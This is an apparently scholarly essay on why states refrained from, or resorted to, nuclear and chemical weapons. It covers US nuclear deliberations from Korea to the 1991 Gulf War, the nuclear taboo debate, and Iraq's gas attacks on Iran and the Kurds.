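In the spring of 1954 Vietnamese Communist forces, who had no nuclear weapons, surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured an American air strike, and officers at the Pentagon studied whether a few tactical atomic bombs could break the siege. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, opposed intervention. President Eisenhower would not intervene without the support of Congress and allies, Britain refused to join, and the garrison surrendered on 7 May. According to his biographer Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower said he had rejected the bomb because Americans could not use it on Asians twice in ten years. Archivists have since cast doubt on Ambrose's accounts of his interviews, so the story is uncertain evidence of moral restraint.

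A few months later China began shelling Quemoy and Matsu, small islands that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held just off the mainland. Dulles told the press in December 1954 that American policy would gradually include atomic weapons "as conventional weapons for tactical purposes", and in March 1955 Eisenhower compared them to bullets. China stopped the shelling that spring. When China resumed it in 1958, American air force plans relied on atomic strikes against Chinese airfields, but Eisenhower insisted that any first response be conventional.

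By August 1958 Eisenhower had concluded that world opinion had defeated the policy of treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon. He said that month that the new thermonuclear weapons were tremendously powerful but not as powerful as world opinion. Dulles had told the National Security Council in May 1957 that if America used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". Both men were restrained by other people's aversion to nuclear weapons, which they did not share.

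### Vietnam

North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons either, and the United States dropped conventional bombs on Vietnam with the combined explosive force of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. The most serious move towards nuclear use came early in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops besieged about 6,000 American marines and South Vietnamese soldiers at Khe Sanh. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the American commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, whether the area contained suitable nuclear targets. Westmoreland replied that he saw no need for nuclear weapons yet, but that they or chemical agents should be considered if the situation near the border worsened dramatically. His staff drew up a secret plan called Fracture Jaw, which he approved on 10 February.

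Four members of JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, had already made the case against such a plan in a 1966 study of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They found few worthwhile targets, because the enemy moved in small groups under forest cover. But American forces depended on a few large bases and ports, which would be very exposed if the Soviet Union or China gave its ally nuclear weapons. Collins had made nearly the same point about Pusan and Inchon thirteen years earlier. The four scientists also expected American first use to have bad political effects everywhere.

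President Lyndon Johnson stopped the nuclear planning when his adviser Walt Rostow told him of it. The order reached Westmoreland on 12 February, and the marines held Khe Sanh without nuclear weapons. Tom Johnson, the aide who took notes at the president's meetings, later said that the president had feared a wider war, with China entering as it had in Korea. Westmoreland wrote in his memoirs that officials in Washington also feared that the press would find out, and that refusing even to study the option was a mistake.

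Johnson's order was firmer than anything Eisenhower did in 1953, because it stopped planning for nuclear use as well as the use itself. Fear of China and fear of exposure are both consistent with the record as motives, but Johnson would have had no reason to fear exposure unless the public saw nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. Richard Nixon was less inhibited in private. In a taped conversation in April 1972, he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that he would rather use the nuclear bomb than bomb North Vietnam's dikes, and Kissinger replied that this would be too much.

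### Iraq, 1991

The Gulf War is the clearest of these tests because Iraq had no nuclear patron. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Soviet Union was cooperating with Washington, and the United States had many thousands of warheads. Tannenwald argues that a small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert and would have killed few civilians.

General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the 1991 Gulf War, doubted that nuclear weapons would be useful against Iraq's army. His memoir, *My American Journey* (1995), recalls that the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked him to look into nuclear options. A small team found that seriously damaging one dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of tactical weapons. Powell showed Cheney the result and then had it destroyed. *A World Transformed* (1998), by President George Bush and his adviser Brent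 Scowcroft, says that Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used its chemical weapons, but did not withdraw the threat in public.

Bush's private decision is better evidence of a norm than Powell's study, because he ruled out using nuclear weapons even if Iraq broke the ban on gas. But his coalition expected to win with conventional arms, so he gave up little by ruling them out.

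### Tannenwald's taboo and its rivals

Tannenwald defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, so years without use do not prove that it exists. Her evidence comes from leaders' statements and changes in government policy. She traces the belief to protest movements, non-nuclear states working through the United Nations, Soviet propaganda, individual leaders, and the habit that formed as each crisis passed without a nuclear attack. In her account, the taboo grew against the wishes of the United States, the strongest nuclear power, whose officials wanted to keep the bomb usable and spent much of the 1950s arguing that it was a normal weapon.

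She also points to behaviour that fear of retaliation does not explain. Besides the American cases of Vietnam and Iraq, she cites Britain, which did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union, which accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. Several states without the bomb attacked states that had it, which suggests that they did not expect a nuclear response. She claims that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but not that it explains most of the record.

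Some of her examples are weak evidence because the government involved probably saw no real use for nuclear weapons. Britain could retake the Falkland Islands without them, and the Soviet army in Afghanistan was fighting scattered guerrillas. Korea, Vietnam and Iraq are stronger cases because officials seriously considered using nuclear weapons in each war.

The best-documented rival explanation is that there were few good targets. Collins, the four scientists and Powell each reached that conclusion in a different war. But they were looking for troops to hit. The United States had chosen cities as targets in 1945, and China and North Vietnam had cities too. Officials found few targets partly because they no longer considered destroying a city an ordinary way to win a limited war.

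A shortage of bombs explains restraint only in the early years. The shortage still mattered when officials considered war on China itself. According to a policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan*, overthrowing the Chinese government might use up a significant share of the atomic stockpile. The United States had more than a thousand warheads by the end of 1953, so scarcity cannot explain its restraint in Vietnam or Iraq.

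A better defense of the reciprocity account is that the United States feared a Soviet response on the victim's behalf. According to the same policy paper, Soviet intervention was probable and the risk of global war very high. Fear of Soviet or Chinese involvement could explain American restraint in Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Vietnam, but not in Iraq.

The political scientist T. V. Paul proposes a fourth explanation in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009). He prefers the word "tradition" because nuclear states still plan to use the weapons and some still threaten to, which a true taboo would rule out. Paul argues that leaders hold back because an attack would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent that other nuclear states could follow. Dulles's remark about Germany fits this argument. The worry about precedent is still a form of reciprocity, though the feared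 reply would come years later and from a different state.

Paul and Tannenwald disagree about what would happen if using nuclear weapons offered greater advantages. If restraint depends on reputation, a leader who stood to gain enough might accept the damage, and a government that already had a bad reputation would have less to lose. If leaders regard the weapon as wrong in itself, they should refuse to weigh the gain at all. Eisenhower weighed it openly in 1953, when the aversion existed mainly among other people, whose reactions he counted as a disadvantage. Tannenwald accepts this about the 1950s and thinks that later leaders took the prohibition for granted, but those leaders also had stronger conventional forces and fought smaller wars.

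### Would the public hold a leader back?

Eisenhower and Dulles believed that the public would punish nuclear use. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested this by asking Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a strike with conventional missiles and one with two small nuclear missiles. Either strike was expected to kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers randomly varied the conventional strike's chance of success.

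When the nuclear and conventional options each had a 90 per cent chance of success, only about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional option's chance dropped to 45 per cent, about half did. Respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many set it aside for a military advantage, which people who held a taboo would not be expected to do.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino, used a harsher scenario modeled on the choice of 1945. In it, Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, sinks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the toll at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the advance stalls. Respondents could continue a ground war that would kill another 20,000 Americans, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The researchers randomly varied the weapon and the number of Iranian dead.

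| Attack on Mashhad | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Respondents who preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | about 56 per cent |
| Nuclear | 2 million | about 48 per cent |
| Conventional | 100,000 | about 67 per cent |

With the death toll held at 100,000, replacing conventional bombs with a nuclear one lowered support by about eleven points. This drop is one measure of the special stigma on nuclear weapons, and it was too small to produce a majority against using one. Raising the toll to two million lowered support by only eight more points. At either toll, about 59 per cent of respondents said they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear attack.

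Later work has supported these results in part. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. People in all these countries preferred conventional weapons when other things were equal but accepted nuclear ones that worked better, and their support fell as civilian deaths rose. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran experiment, adding questions about ethics and the law of war, and concluded that norms against attacking civilians significantly constrain American opinion. In other versions, support dropped when respondents learned about the disadvantages of nuclear use. Researchers can therefore change people's answers by changing what they think about just beforehand, and in a real crisis politicians, officers and journalists would do the same.

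The surveys also leave out much of what restrained Eisenhower and Johnson. Respondents knew how many deaths each option would cause, and they did not face angry allies or a Soviet air force. Reid Pauly, who studied records of Cold War wargames played by American officials and experts, found that players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys would suggest and worried about retaliation and reputation. The surveys are good evidence that a leader facing a non-nuclear enemy could win public approval for a nuclear attack, but not that a leader would want to make one.

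### What nuclear states promise

Since the 1970s nuclear governments have formally committed to some of this restraint. A 1967 treaty created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America and led the United States to accept its first legal limit on using the weapon. Later treaties created zones in the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia, but not all the nuclear powers have accepted the protocols that would bind them. In 1978 the United States and other nuclear powers gave "negative security assurances", promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states have agreed not to have the weapon. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises restated their assurances in 1995.

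The conditions differ from state to state:

| State | Promise to states without nuclear weapons | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| China | Never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, and never to use them first against anyone | None stated |
| United States (2022 policy) | Not to use or threaten to use them against treaty members | States that break their non-proliferation obligations |
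| Britain (2021 policy) | Not to use or threaten to use them against treaty members | States in material breach; London may review the promise if chemical, biological or comparable new threats require it |
| France | Not to use them against treaty members | States that break their non-proliferation obligations |
| Russia | Not to use them against treaty members | States that attack Russia or its allies together with a nuclear power |
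| India | Not to use them against states without them | A major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces |
| North Korea | Not to use them against states without them | States that join a nuclear power in attacking it |

The British reservation and the Indian exception resemble the no-first-use reservations to the Geneva Protocol, except that a breach involving a different weapon can also release the nuclear state from its commitment. A state without nuclear weapons could lose its protection by using gas. The Russian and North Korean exceptions make a weak state's safety depend on its allies and partners. Russia widened its exception in November 2024, when it announced in a new doctrine that it would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack.

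Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state. Since Russia invaded in 2022, Vladimir Putin has repeatedly hinted at nuclear use to deter American and European governments from helping Ukraine. He has directed the threats chiefly at the states that could retaliate, but Ukraine has no means of its own to enforce the promise.

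International law gives states without nuclear weapons limited help. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

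## Iraqi gas against Iran and the Kurds, 1983–91

Between 1983 and 1991 Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq faced several very different opponents. Iran could barely retaliate in kind against a gas attack, and Iraq's own Kurdish and Shia citizens could not do so at all. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 included the United States, which had gas and nuclear weapons. Iraq gassed the Iranians and the Kurds, tried to gas the Shia rebels, and did not gas the coalition. Its record therefore allows a fuller comparison of how one state treated different opponents than the records of Italy or Japan. Iraq's decisions are also easier to study, because American forces captured millions of pages of government papers and thousands of hours of tape in 2003.

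### Gas against superior numbers

Saddam invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 and expected to win in about five days. By early 1982 his army was on the defensive against Iranian human-wave attacks that often included unarmed child soldiers. He pulled out of Iran that June and called for a ceasefire, but Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, chose to invade Iraq. Iraqi forces first used gas on Iranian troops in 1983. In a February 1984 press release, Iraq warned the invaders that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide".

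Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that up to 1988 it had used 1,800 tons of mustard gas and 740 tons of the nerve agents tabun and sarin, in about 100,000 bombs, shells and rockets. These figures appear in *Part I* of the Wilson Center's three-part study of captured Iraqi records. Iraq was deceiving the same inspectors about its germ weapons, so its figures for gas may be too low.

At first the Iraqi army used gas to break up Iranian attacks. Between 1986 and 1988 it made gas a regular part of its own offensives, and infantry in protective suits routinely advanced as soon as a chemical bombardment ended. In April 1988 it used gas when it recaptured the Fao peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Persian Gulf. Taha Yasin Ramadan, a former vice president, told American interrogators that chemical weapons had saved Iraq in the ground fighting. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the 2004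 report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's banned weapons, describes him as one of Saddam's more independent-minded subordinates. The gain from using gas was therefore very large, perhaps the survival of the government.

Iraq's gas also harmed its own troops. At Fao the wind blew it back over Iraqi lines, and on other occasions Iraqi units gassed their own men by mistake. In June 1985 the army deliberately gassed one of its own regiments in a drill meant to overcome the soldiers' fear of gas.

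### What the UN teams found

Iran first complained to the United Nations in November 1983. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent specialists to investigate in 1984, 1986 and 1987, and three times in 1988. The Wilson Center's *Part II* sets out their findings. The first team, in March 1984, examined hospital patients and Iraqi aerial bombs and identified mustard gas and tabun. The second team, in 1986, found that Iraq was using gas more widely, mostly mustard with some nerve agent. Nerve agents disperse quickly, so the teams, which arrived days or weeks after an attack, were more likely to find mustard. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs*, the 1986 report led Pérez de Cuéllar to formally accuse Iraq and call on it to stop violating the Geneva Protocol.

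Estimates of Iranian casualties have grown with time. One from July 1986 gave about 10,000. A later one puts the number of Iranians exposed to Iraqi gas at 100,000, of whom nearly 30,000 were still receiving follow-up care three decades later. Neither estimate is a death toll. The later one includes people who became ill years after the war, since mustard gas often causes lasting lung damage.

Iraq gassed towns as well as troops. In June 1987 its aircraft dropped mustard gas on Sardasht, in north-western Iran, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devasted Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) calls this the first chemical attack aimed at a purely civilian population, but Italy had gassed Ethiopian villages half a century earlier.

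Iraq denied the gas attacks for years, then claimed that Iran had started them. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, made the first public admission by an Iraqi official in Bonn on 1 July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Admits Chemical Arms Use* quotes him as saying that "Iran started its use" and that a UN report had found use by both sides. Saddam told visiting American senators in April 1990 that Iran had used gas at Khorramshahr, an Iranian border city that Iraq captured in 1980. The claim mattered legally because Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931 with a no-first-use reservation, so an Iranian gas attack would have released it from its promise.

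Iraq's own records contradict the claim. Before April 1987, its military intelligence service had recorded only four Iranian uses of gas, all tear gas, the earliest in 1983. When the UN team offered in March 1986 to investigate Iraq's accusations, Iraqi officials declined. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former army chief of staff who defected, said he believed Iraq had been the first to use chemical weapons.

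### Iran's own gas

Unlike Ethiopia's, Iran's inability to retaliate in kind was partly its own choice. According to both American diplomatic files and Iraqi intelligence records, Iran's chemical programme dates to 1983, the year Iraqi use became serious. In April 1984 Iran's ambassador to the UN, Said Rajaie Khorassani, announced that Iran could make such weapons and might use them if Iraq repeated its "crime", but only after all other means of stopping Iraq had failed. These conditions are close to those for a lawful belligerent reprisal. The Protocol itself would probably have allowed Iran to retaliate in kind, since Iraq had broken it first.

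The programme moved slowly. Iraq had begun work in the early 1970s, had help from Egyptian scientists, and bought what it needed in Europe without obstruction until 1984. That year the United States publicly condemned Iraqi gas attacks and tightened its export rules, and other governments followed. The Wilson Center's *Part III* points out that the restrictions hampered Iran more than Iraq, which had already built its industry on the open market. The main practical measure other countries took against chemical warfare therefore made it harder for Iran to acquire a deterrent, much as the arms embargo of 1935 had weakened Ethiopia.

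Not everyone accepts that Iran's chemical weapons programme began in 1983. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, a critical review by Zanders, infers from Iran's rush to get protective gear in late 1983 and early 1984 that any programme had not got far by then. Many Western reports place its beginning in the mid-1980s. When Iran joined the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, it declared 24 tons of mustard agents, less than 1 per cent of what Iraq admitted to using, and said it had produced them all in 1987 and 1988.

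Iran has always said it never put the agent into weapons. In 2011 and 2012 Libyan rebels found 517 artillery shells and eight aerial bombs filled with mustard gas and carrying Persian markings. The shells might have been captured Iraqi ones, but Iranian ground forces never overran an Iraqi military airfield, so the bombs are hard to explain that way. Press reports, Iraqi and Egyptian intelligence and American officials all described a 1987 deal in which Iran gave Libya chemical weapons in exchange for sea mines or Scud missiles. The NTI's *Iran Chemical Chronology* records that in 1998 Iran told the organisation overseeing the 1993 treaty that it had possessed chemical weapons late in the war.

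Whether Iran used chemical weapons is less certain. Between 9 April 1987 and 28 May 1988 Iraqi military intelligence logged six Iranian mustard attacks, one with phosgene and one with an unidentified gas. Iraq showed the UN team 141 mortar rounds that it said it had captured from Iran. The team found no mustard in them, only a trace of a related chemical, and noted that Iraq had launchers that could fire the rounds. But Iraqi scientists tested a captured Iranian round and reported mustard whose composition differed from Iraq's own. William Webster, the American director of central intelligence, testified in 1989 that Iran had used gas in retaliation. Iran rejects the charge, and its Permanent Mission to the United Nations did so again in its *Letter dated 30 July 2002 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2002).

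Zanders objects that even if the Iraqi reports are true, "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity". Other researchers give the reports more weight because Iraqi officers wrote them to inform their own troops, not to persuade foreigners. The files also contain no claim that Iran gassed first, which a forger working for Saddam would have wanted to include. The files support some experimental or local Iranian use in the last sixteen months of the war, on a scale too small to affect the fighting.

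Iranian leaders said they held back because of a religious ruling by Khomeini against making and using chemical weapons, but nobody has published its text. The prime minister, Mir-Hussein Mousavi, said in late 1987 that Iran would produce the weapons only "when Islam allows us and when we are compelled to do so". Iran was producing mustard agent that year, so the ruling either did not exist in the form later claimed or did not bind the people running the programme. It may still have made some commanders reluctant.

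Other motives fit the record better. An Iranian gas attack would have weakened Iran's appeals to the UN, which were among the isolated government's few diplomatic assets. Iraq controlled the air and could have responded on a far larger scale. The shipment to Libya suggests that Iranian leaders thought a few hundred chemical munitions would be more useful as payment for missiles or mines than on the battlefield.

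Iran's threats did not restrain Iraq. Iraqi intelligence warned that Iran was likely to attack cities with gas, "especially Baghdad", which was much closer to the front than Tehran. In April 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of Iran's parliament, said Iran could equip all its forces with chemical weapons when necessary. Iraq gassed Iranian troops more heavily that year than in any other. In terms of the inequality, the chance p of retaliation in kind had risen above zero, but L, the harm it could do, was still small compared with g. Iran's experience suggests that a token stock of a banned weapon gives its owner little more protection than having none.

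### Gas and the ceasefire

The Security Council had called for a ceasefire in July 1987, and Iran accepted it on 18 July 1988. By then it had lost Fao and several other battles, its economy was exhausted, and it had fought the US Navy in the Gulf. On 3 July an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

At different times, Saddam credited several weapons with forcing Iran to accept a ceasefire. He told his minister for military industry that the Fao offensive and the missile attacks on Tehran between February and April 1988 had done so. The Iraq Survey Group summarised his view differently, reporting that he believed gas had halted Iran's ground attacks while missiles broke its political will. He had an interest in overrating weapons he had personally promoted.

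Khomeini gave his reasons for accepting a ceasefire in a July 1988 letter to Iranian officials, which Rafsanjani made public in 2006. He quoted a commander who saw no prospect of victory for five years without vast new supplies of arms, and he also mentioned Iraq's extensive use of chemical weapons and Iran's lack of means to counter them. It is less clear how much the fear of gas attacks on cities mattered. Iraq's missiles on Tehran carried only explosives, but a large part of the population fled, and after the attack on Halabja that March people had good reason to fear that a later missile would carry gas. No record shows that Iraq planned such an attack, or that fear of one decided the matter for him.

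### Halabja

Iranian troops and Kurdish rebels allied with Iran took Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq near the Iranian border, on 15 March 1988, and Iraqi aircraft gassed it the next day. Most of the dead were residents. The Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991* says that Iraq used mustard, tabun, sarin and VX, another nerve agent, and that about 5,000 people died and 10,000 suffered blindness, maiming or disfigurement. In the part of his review on Halabja, published on The Trench, Zanders gives a range of 3,200 to more than 5,500 deaths. The lower figure is the number of victims whose names researchers collected from survivors, so it is close to a minimum. The usual figure of 5,000 is an estimate.

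Iraq blamed Iran, and some American intelligence officers and officials repeated the claim or said that both sides had gassed the town. They cited, among other evidence, victims who seemed to have died of cyanide, which they thought only Iran would have used. Zanders finds no clear proof that Iraq had made a cyanide weapon, but says it had the materials and equipment to make one. He also notes that Iran had accused Iraq of using cyanide as early as 1986.

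The captured Iraqi files give very little support to the claim that Iran gassed Halabja. Iraqi military telegrams from the days of the attack deal with enemy losses from "special strikes" there. None of the records examined for the Wilson Center's study attributes the attack to Iran. The closest Iranian chemical attack, in place and time, that Iraqi intelligence reported was a bombardment of Iraqi troops with twenty mustard shells on 30 March, two weeks later.

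### The Anfal campaign

Halabja was the deadliest single gas attack on the Kurds, but Iraq was already gassing their villages as part of a larger operation. As early as November 1983, Washington had a report that Iraq was using gas against "Kurdish insurgents". In March 1987, Saddam gave his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid full authority over northern Iraq. That June, al-Majid ordered army commanders to bombard, at any hour, the zones he had closed to habitation, so as to kill as many of the people there as possible. The government's Anfal campaign, named after a chapter of the Quran about the spoils of war, ran from February to September 1988.

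Human Rights Watch interviewed hundreds of survivors in 1992 and 1993. The survivors described a pattern in which gas and conventional bombing drove people out of their villages, and troops then rounded them up, bulldozed the houses and trucked the captives to camps. Firing squads shot most of the men, and in some districts women and children too, beside mass graves. Gas therefore caused only a small part of the deaths. The army used it mainly to terrify people without masks or shelters into leaving places it had failed for years to clear.

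Evidence of the gas attacks on the Kurds includes tons of Iraqi police and intelligence files that Kurdish rebels seized when they briefly captured the northern cities in March 1991. The rebels also found tapes of al-Majid's meetings with party officials. On one, from 1987 or 1988, he promises to kill the villagers with chemical weapons, asks who is going to say anything, and dismisses the international community with an obscenity. Investigators who dug at the village of Birjinni in 1992 took soil from bomb craters, and British chemists found residues of mustard and sarin in it.

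Al-Majid expected third parties to impose almost no penalty, and he said so to an audience that had no reason to doubt him. His reasoning resembles what the reciprocity account predicts when the victim is helpless. But he did not argue that gas was an ordinary weapon, and his asking who would complain implies that he knew there was something to complain about.

Estimates of the total killed in Anfal differ by more than three times:

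| Source of the estimate | Deaths in Anfal, by all means |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, 1993 | at least 50,000, possibly 100,000 |
| Al-Majid, to Kurdish negotiators in 1991 | no more than 100,000 |
| Kurdish officials | 182,000 |

Human Rights Watch based its estimate on interviews and lists of the missing. The Kurdish figure began as a rough calculation from the number of destroyed villages. Al-Majid gave his own figure while objecting to the Kurdish one, and the Kurds who were present said he was angry. His is the only estimate from the side that did the killing, but he had no reason to have counted carefully.

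Prosecutions followed Saddam's fall. He was on trial for Anfal when the government hanged him in December 2006 for an earlier massacre. In June 2007 an Iraqi tribunal sentenced al-Majid and two senior officers to death for genocide. One of the officers, the former defence minister Sultan Hashim Ahmad, had told the Iraq Survey Group that the regular military did not include chemical weapons in its planning, which the group found hard to believe. In January 2010 the tribunal also convicted al-Majid for Halabja, and he was executed within days. A Dutch court had already imprisoned the businessman Frans van Anraat in 2005 for complicity in war crimes because he had sold Iraq chemicals for its gas. The Iraqi trials had serious faults, including political pressure on the judges, but the convictions rested heavily on the records of Saddam's government.

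### A ban between states

The Geneva Protocol did not cover Iraq's gas attacks on Kurdish villages, because the Kurds were Iraqi citizens. It partly covered the attack on Halabja, because Iranian troops held the town and Iraq attacked it as an act of war against Iran. Lawyers could argue in 1988 that customary law already forbade gas in civil wars, but few governments had said so clearly. Outrage over the gassing of the Kurds was one reason governments later did.

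The Genocide Convention, which Iraq had joined in 1959, did apply, because it protects groups inside a state as well as outside it. But only other governments could enforce it. In the 1990s Human Rights Watch tried to persuade several of them to bring a case against Iraq at the International Court of Justice, and none would.

The UN Secretary-General sent experts to investigate only when a member state complained and a government let them in. Iran could and did complain about gas used in its war with Iraq. On 25 August 1988, five days after the ceasefire with Iran took effect, Iraqi aircraft began gassing villages near the Turkish border, and tens of thousands of Kurds fled to Turkey. The Secretary-General asked both Iraq and Turkey to admit a team, and both refused. Iraq called the attacks an internal matter, while Turkey had a Kurdish rebellion of its own and valued its trade with Baghdad.

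The attacks after the ceasefire also undercut Iraq's excuse of military necessity. While Iran was attacking, Iraq could say it faced defeat. By late August the Kurdish rebels had lost their ally and Iraq's whole army was free to fight them, so the government could have won without gas. It used gas because the weapon was quick and risked few Iraqi lives, and because the government had learned from experience to expect no penalty.

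### What the powers did

The UN Security Council took more than four years from Iran's first complaint to pass a resolution devoted to chemical weapons. It adopted Resolution 612 on 9 May 1988, nearly eight weeks after Halabja. According to *Iran-Iraq conflict; chemical weapons use condemned in Security Council* (1988), the resolution vigorously condemned the continued use of gas, expected "both sides" to refrain in future, and asked states to control exports to both. By then, UN experts had repeatedly attributed attacks to Iraq and had attributed none to Iran. By treating the two alike, the Council let Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, claim in Bonn that the UN had found both guilty.

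A mission confirmed in July that Iraq's use of gas was increasing, and another reported on 19 August that Iraqi mustard bombs had hit Iranian civilians. *The Chemical Threat in Iraq's Motives for the Kuwait Invasion* (The Trench, 2013) says that the UN delayed publishing one report until the peace talks with Iran were well under way. It also says that the British ambassador explained the Security Council's silence about the Kurds by saying it did not want to "upset the applecart". The Council passed Resolution 620 on 26 August, a day after the attacks near the Turkish border began. In the resolution (reproduced by the ICRC), the Council said it was "deeply dismayed" and promised to consider effective measures if anyone used gas again, but it took none against Iraq.

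From July 1988, diplomats had a real reason for caution. The war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and they feared that punishing Iraq would restart it. But the Council had been just as mild before then.

Washington knew of the gas attacks early on. Files published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified American documents, show that intelligence reports in late 1983 described "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons. The Reagan administration was then deciding to support Iraq because it feared an Iranian victory more. It limited itself to monitoring the Iraqi programme, citing American neutrality, the need to protect sources and the low chance of success. It publicly condemned Iraq in March 1984 but restored full diplomatic relations that November.

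American officers also gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian forces. Dawn's *Why did US ignore Saddam's assault, use of chemical weapons*, citing reporting in *The New York Times*, says that Iraq recaptured Fao with American planning assistance and that the Pentagon had first-hand knowledge of the gas Iraq used in its offensives. The Wilson Center's study argues that Washington knew far more than it admitted but had little or no power to stop Saddam, who deeply distrusted it. The claim about Washington's lack of power is hard to test because the administration never threatened to withhold the intelligence, which Iraq wanted and was using.

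In September 1988 Secretary of State George Shultz publicly denounced the attacks on the Kurds, and the Senate voted unanimously for broad sanctions on Iraq. The Nation's *Iraq and Poison Gas* blames a pro-Iraq lobby and the White House for blocking them. Farm exporters also opposed the bill, because Iraq bought American grain on government-backed credit. In August, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals* had complained that newspapers printed the UN findings without much condemnation and that Aziz's open admission met no reaction. In January 1989, 149 states gathered in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol in a declaration that did not mention Iraq.

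Aziz had told his questioners in Bonn that there were different views on the matter and that they were living on a "civilized continent". Fascist Italy had excused its use of gas by calling the victims uncivilised. Aziz instead granted that his critics were more civilised, and suggested that they could follow the rule because they were at peace. He also insisted that Iran had used gas first, which he would not have needed to do if he thought the rule did not bind Iraq. The ban led the foreign minister to look for excuses, but it did not change what the air force did.

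### Restraint in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing in mid-January 1991 and retook the country in a four-day ground attack at the end of February. Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but none of the chemical or biological ones it had. At a taped meeting that January, Saddam demanded that germ and chemical weapons be ready for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities". His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programme, assured him that there were no operational problems.

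American leaders had tried to deter Saddam from using gas. President Bush wrote to him on 9 January that he and his country would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker told Aziz the same day that the United States would then aim at "the elimination of the current Iraqi regime". Baker also meant to leave the impression that a nuclear reply was possible, although Bush had privately ruled it out. Sagan (2000), who collects these statements, adds that Bush's advisers had also ruled out answering with gas. The narrow reciprocity account depends on retaliation in kind, but the United States was never going to do that and threatened something worse instead.

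Several Iraqis later said the nuclear threat had worked. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. In 1995 Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors the same explanation for not firing the germ warheads they had just admitted having. *Iraq versus the United States*, a book chapter based on captured records, also concludes that Iraqi leaders held back for fear of American escalation and kept the weapons in reserve as a deterrent of their own.

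Sagan gives reasons to doubt the testimony. Saddam gained sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. At home, saying he had spared Iraq a nuclear attack looked better than admitting fear for his own position. Bush's letter had also threatened the strongest response if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil installations or backed terrorist attacks, and Iraq did both. Sagan calls the evidence inconclusive. Golov (2013) studied captured records for *Deterrence in the Gulf War* and found that American and Israeli threats played only a minimal role.

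The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) reports an argument by David Palkki, who worked at the American archive of captured Iraqi records, that three common explanations do not fully account for Iraq's decision not to use gas in the 1991 war, even together. Saddam thought a nuclear strike was possible whether or not he used gas, and had rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad, so the nuclear threat added less than Washington supposed. He also believed that the United States had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s, which weakened the effect of Baker's warning. Technical failure cannot fully explain the restraint either, because Iraqi missiles did reach Israel and Saudi Arabia.

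Palkki's second point can be disputed, because a ruler may believe that his enemy wants him gone and still doubt that it will do what it would take to remove him. The same January tape is consistent with this reading. Saddam said that if he was absent and his commanders did not hear his voice, somebody else would give them the order to attack. He was planning for a strike after his death or disappearance, and until then he had more to lose by using gas than by keeping it. The coalition stopped short of Baghdad, and he later concluded that his weapons were the reason.

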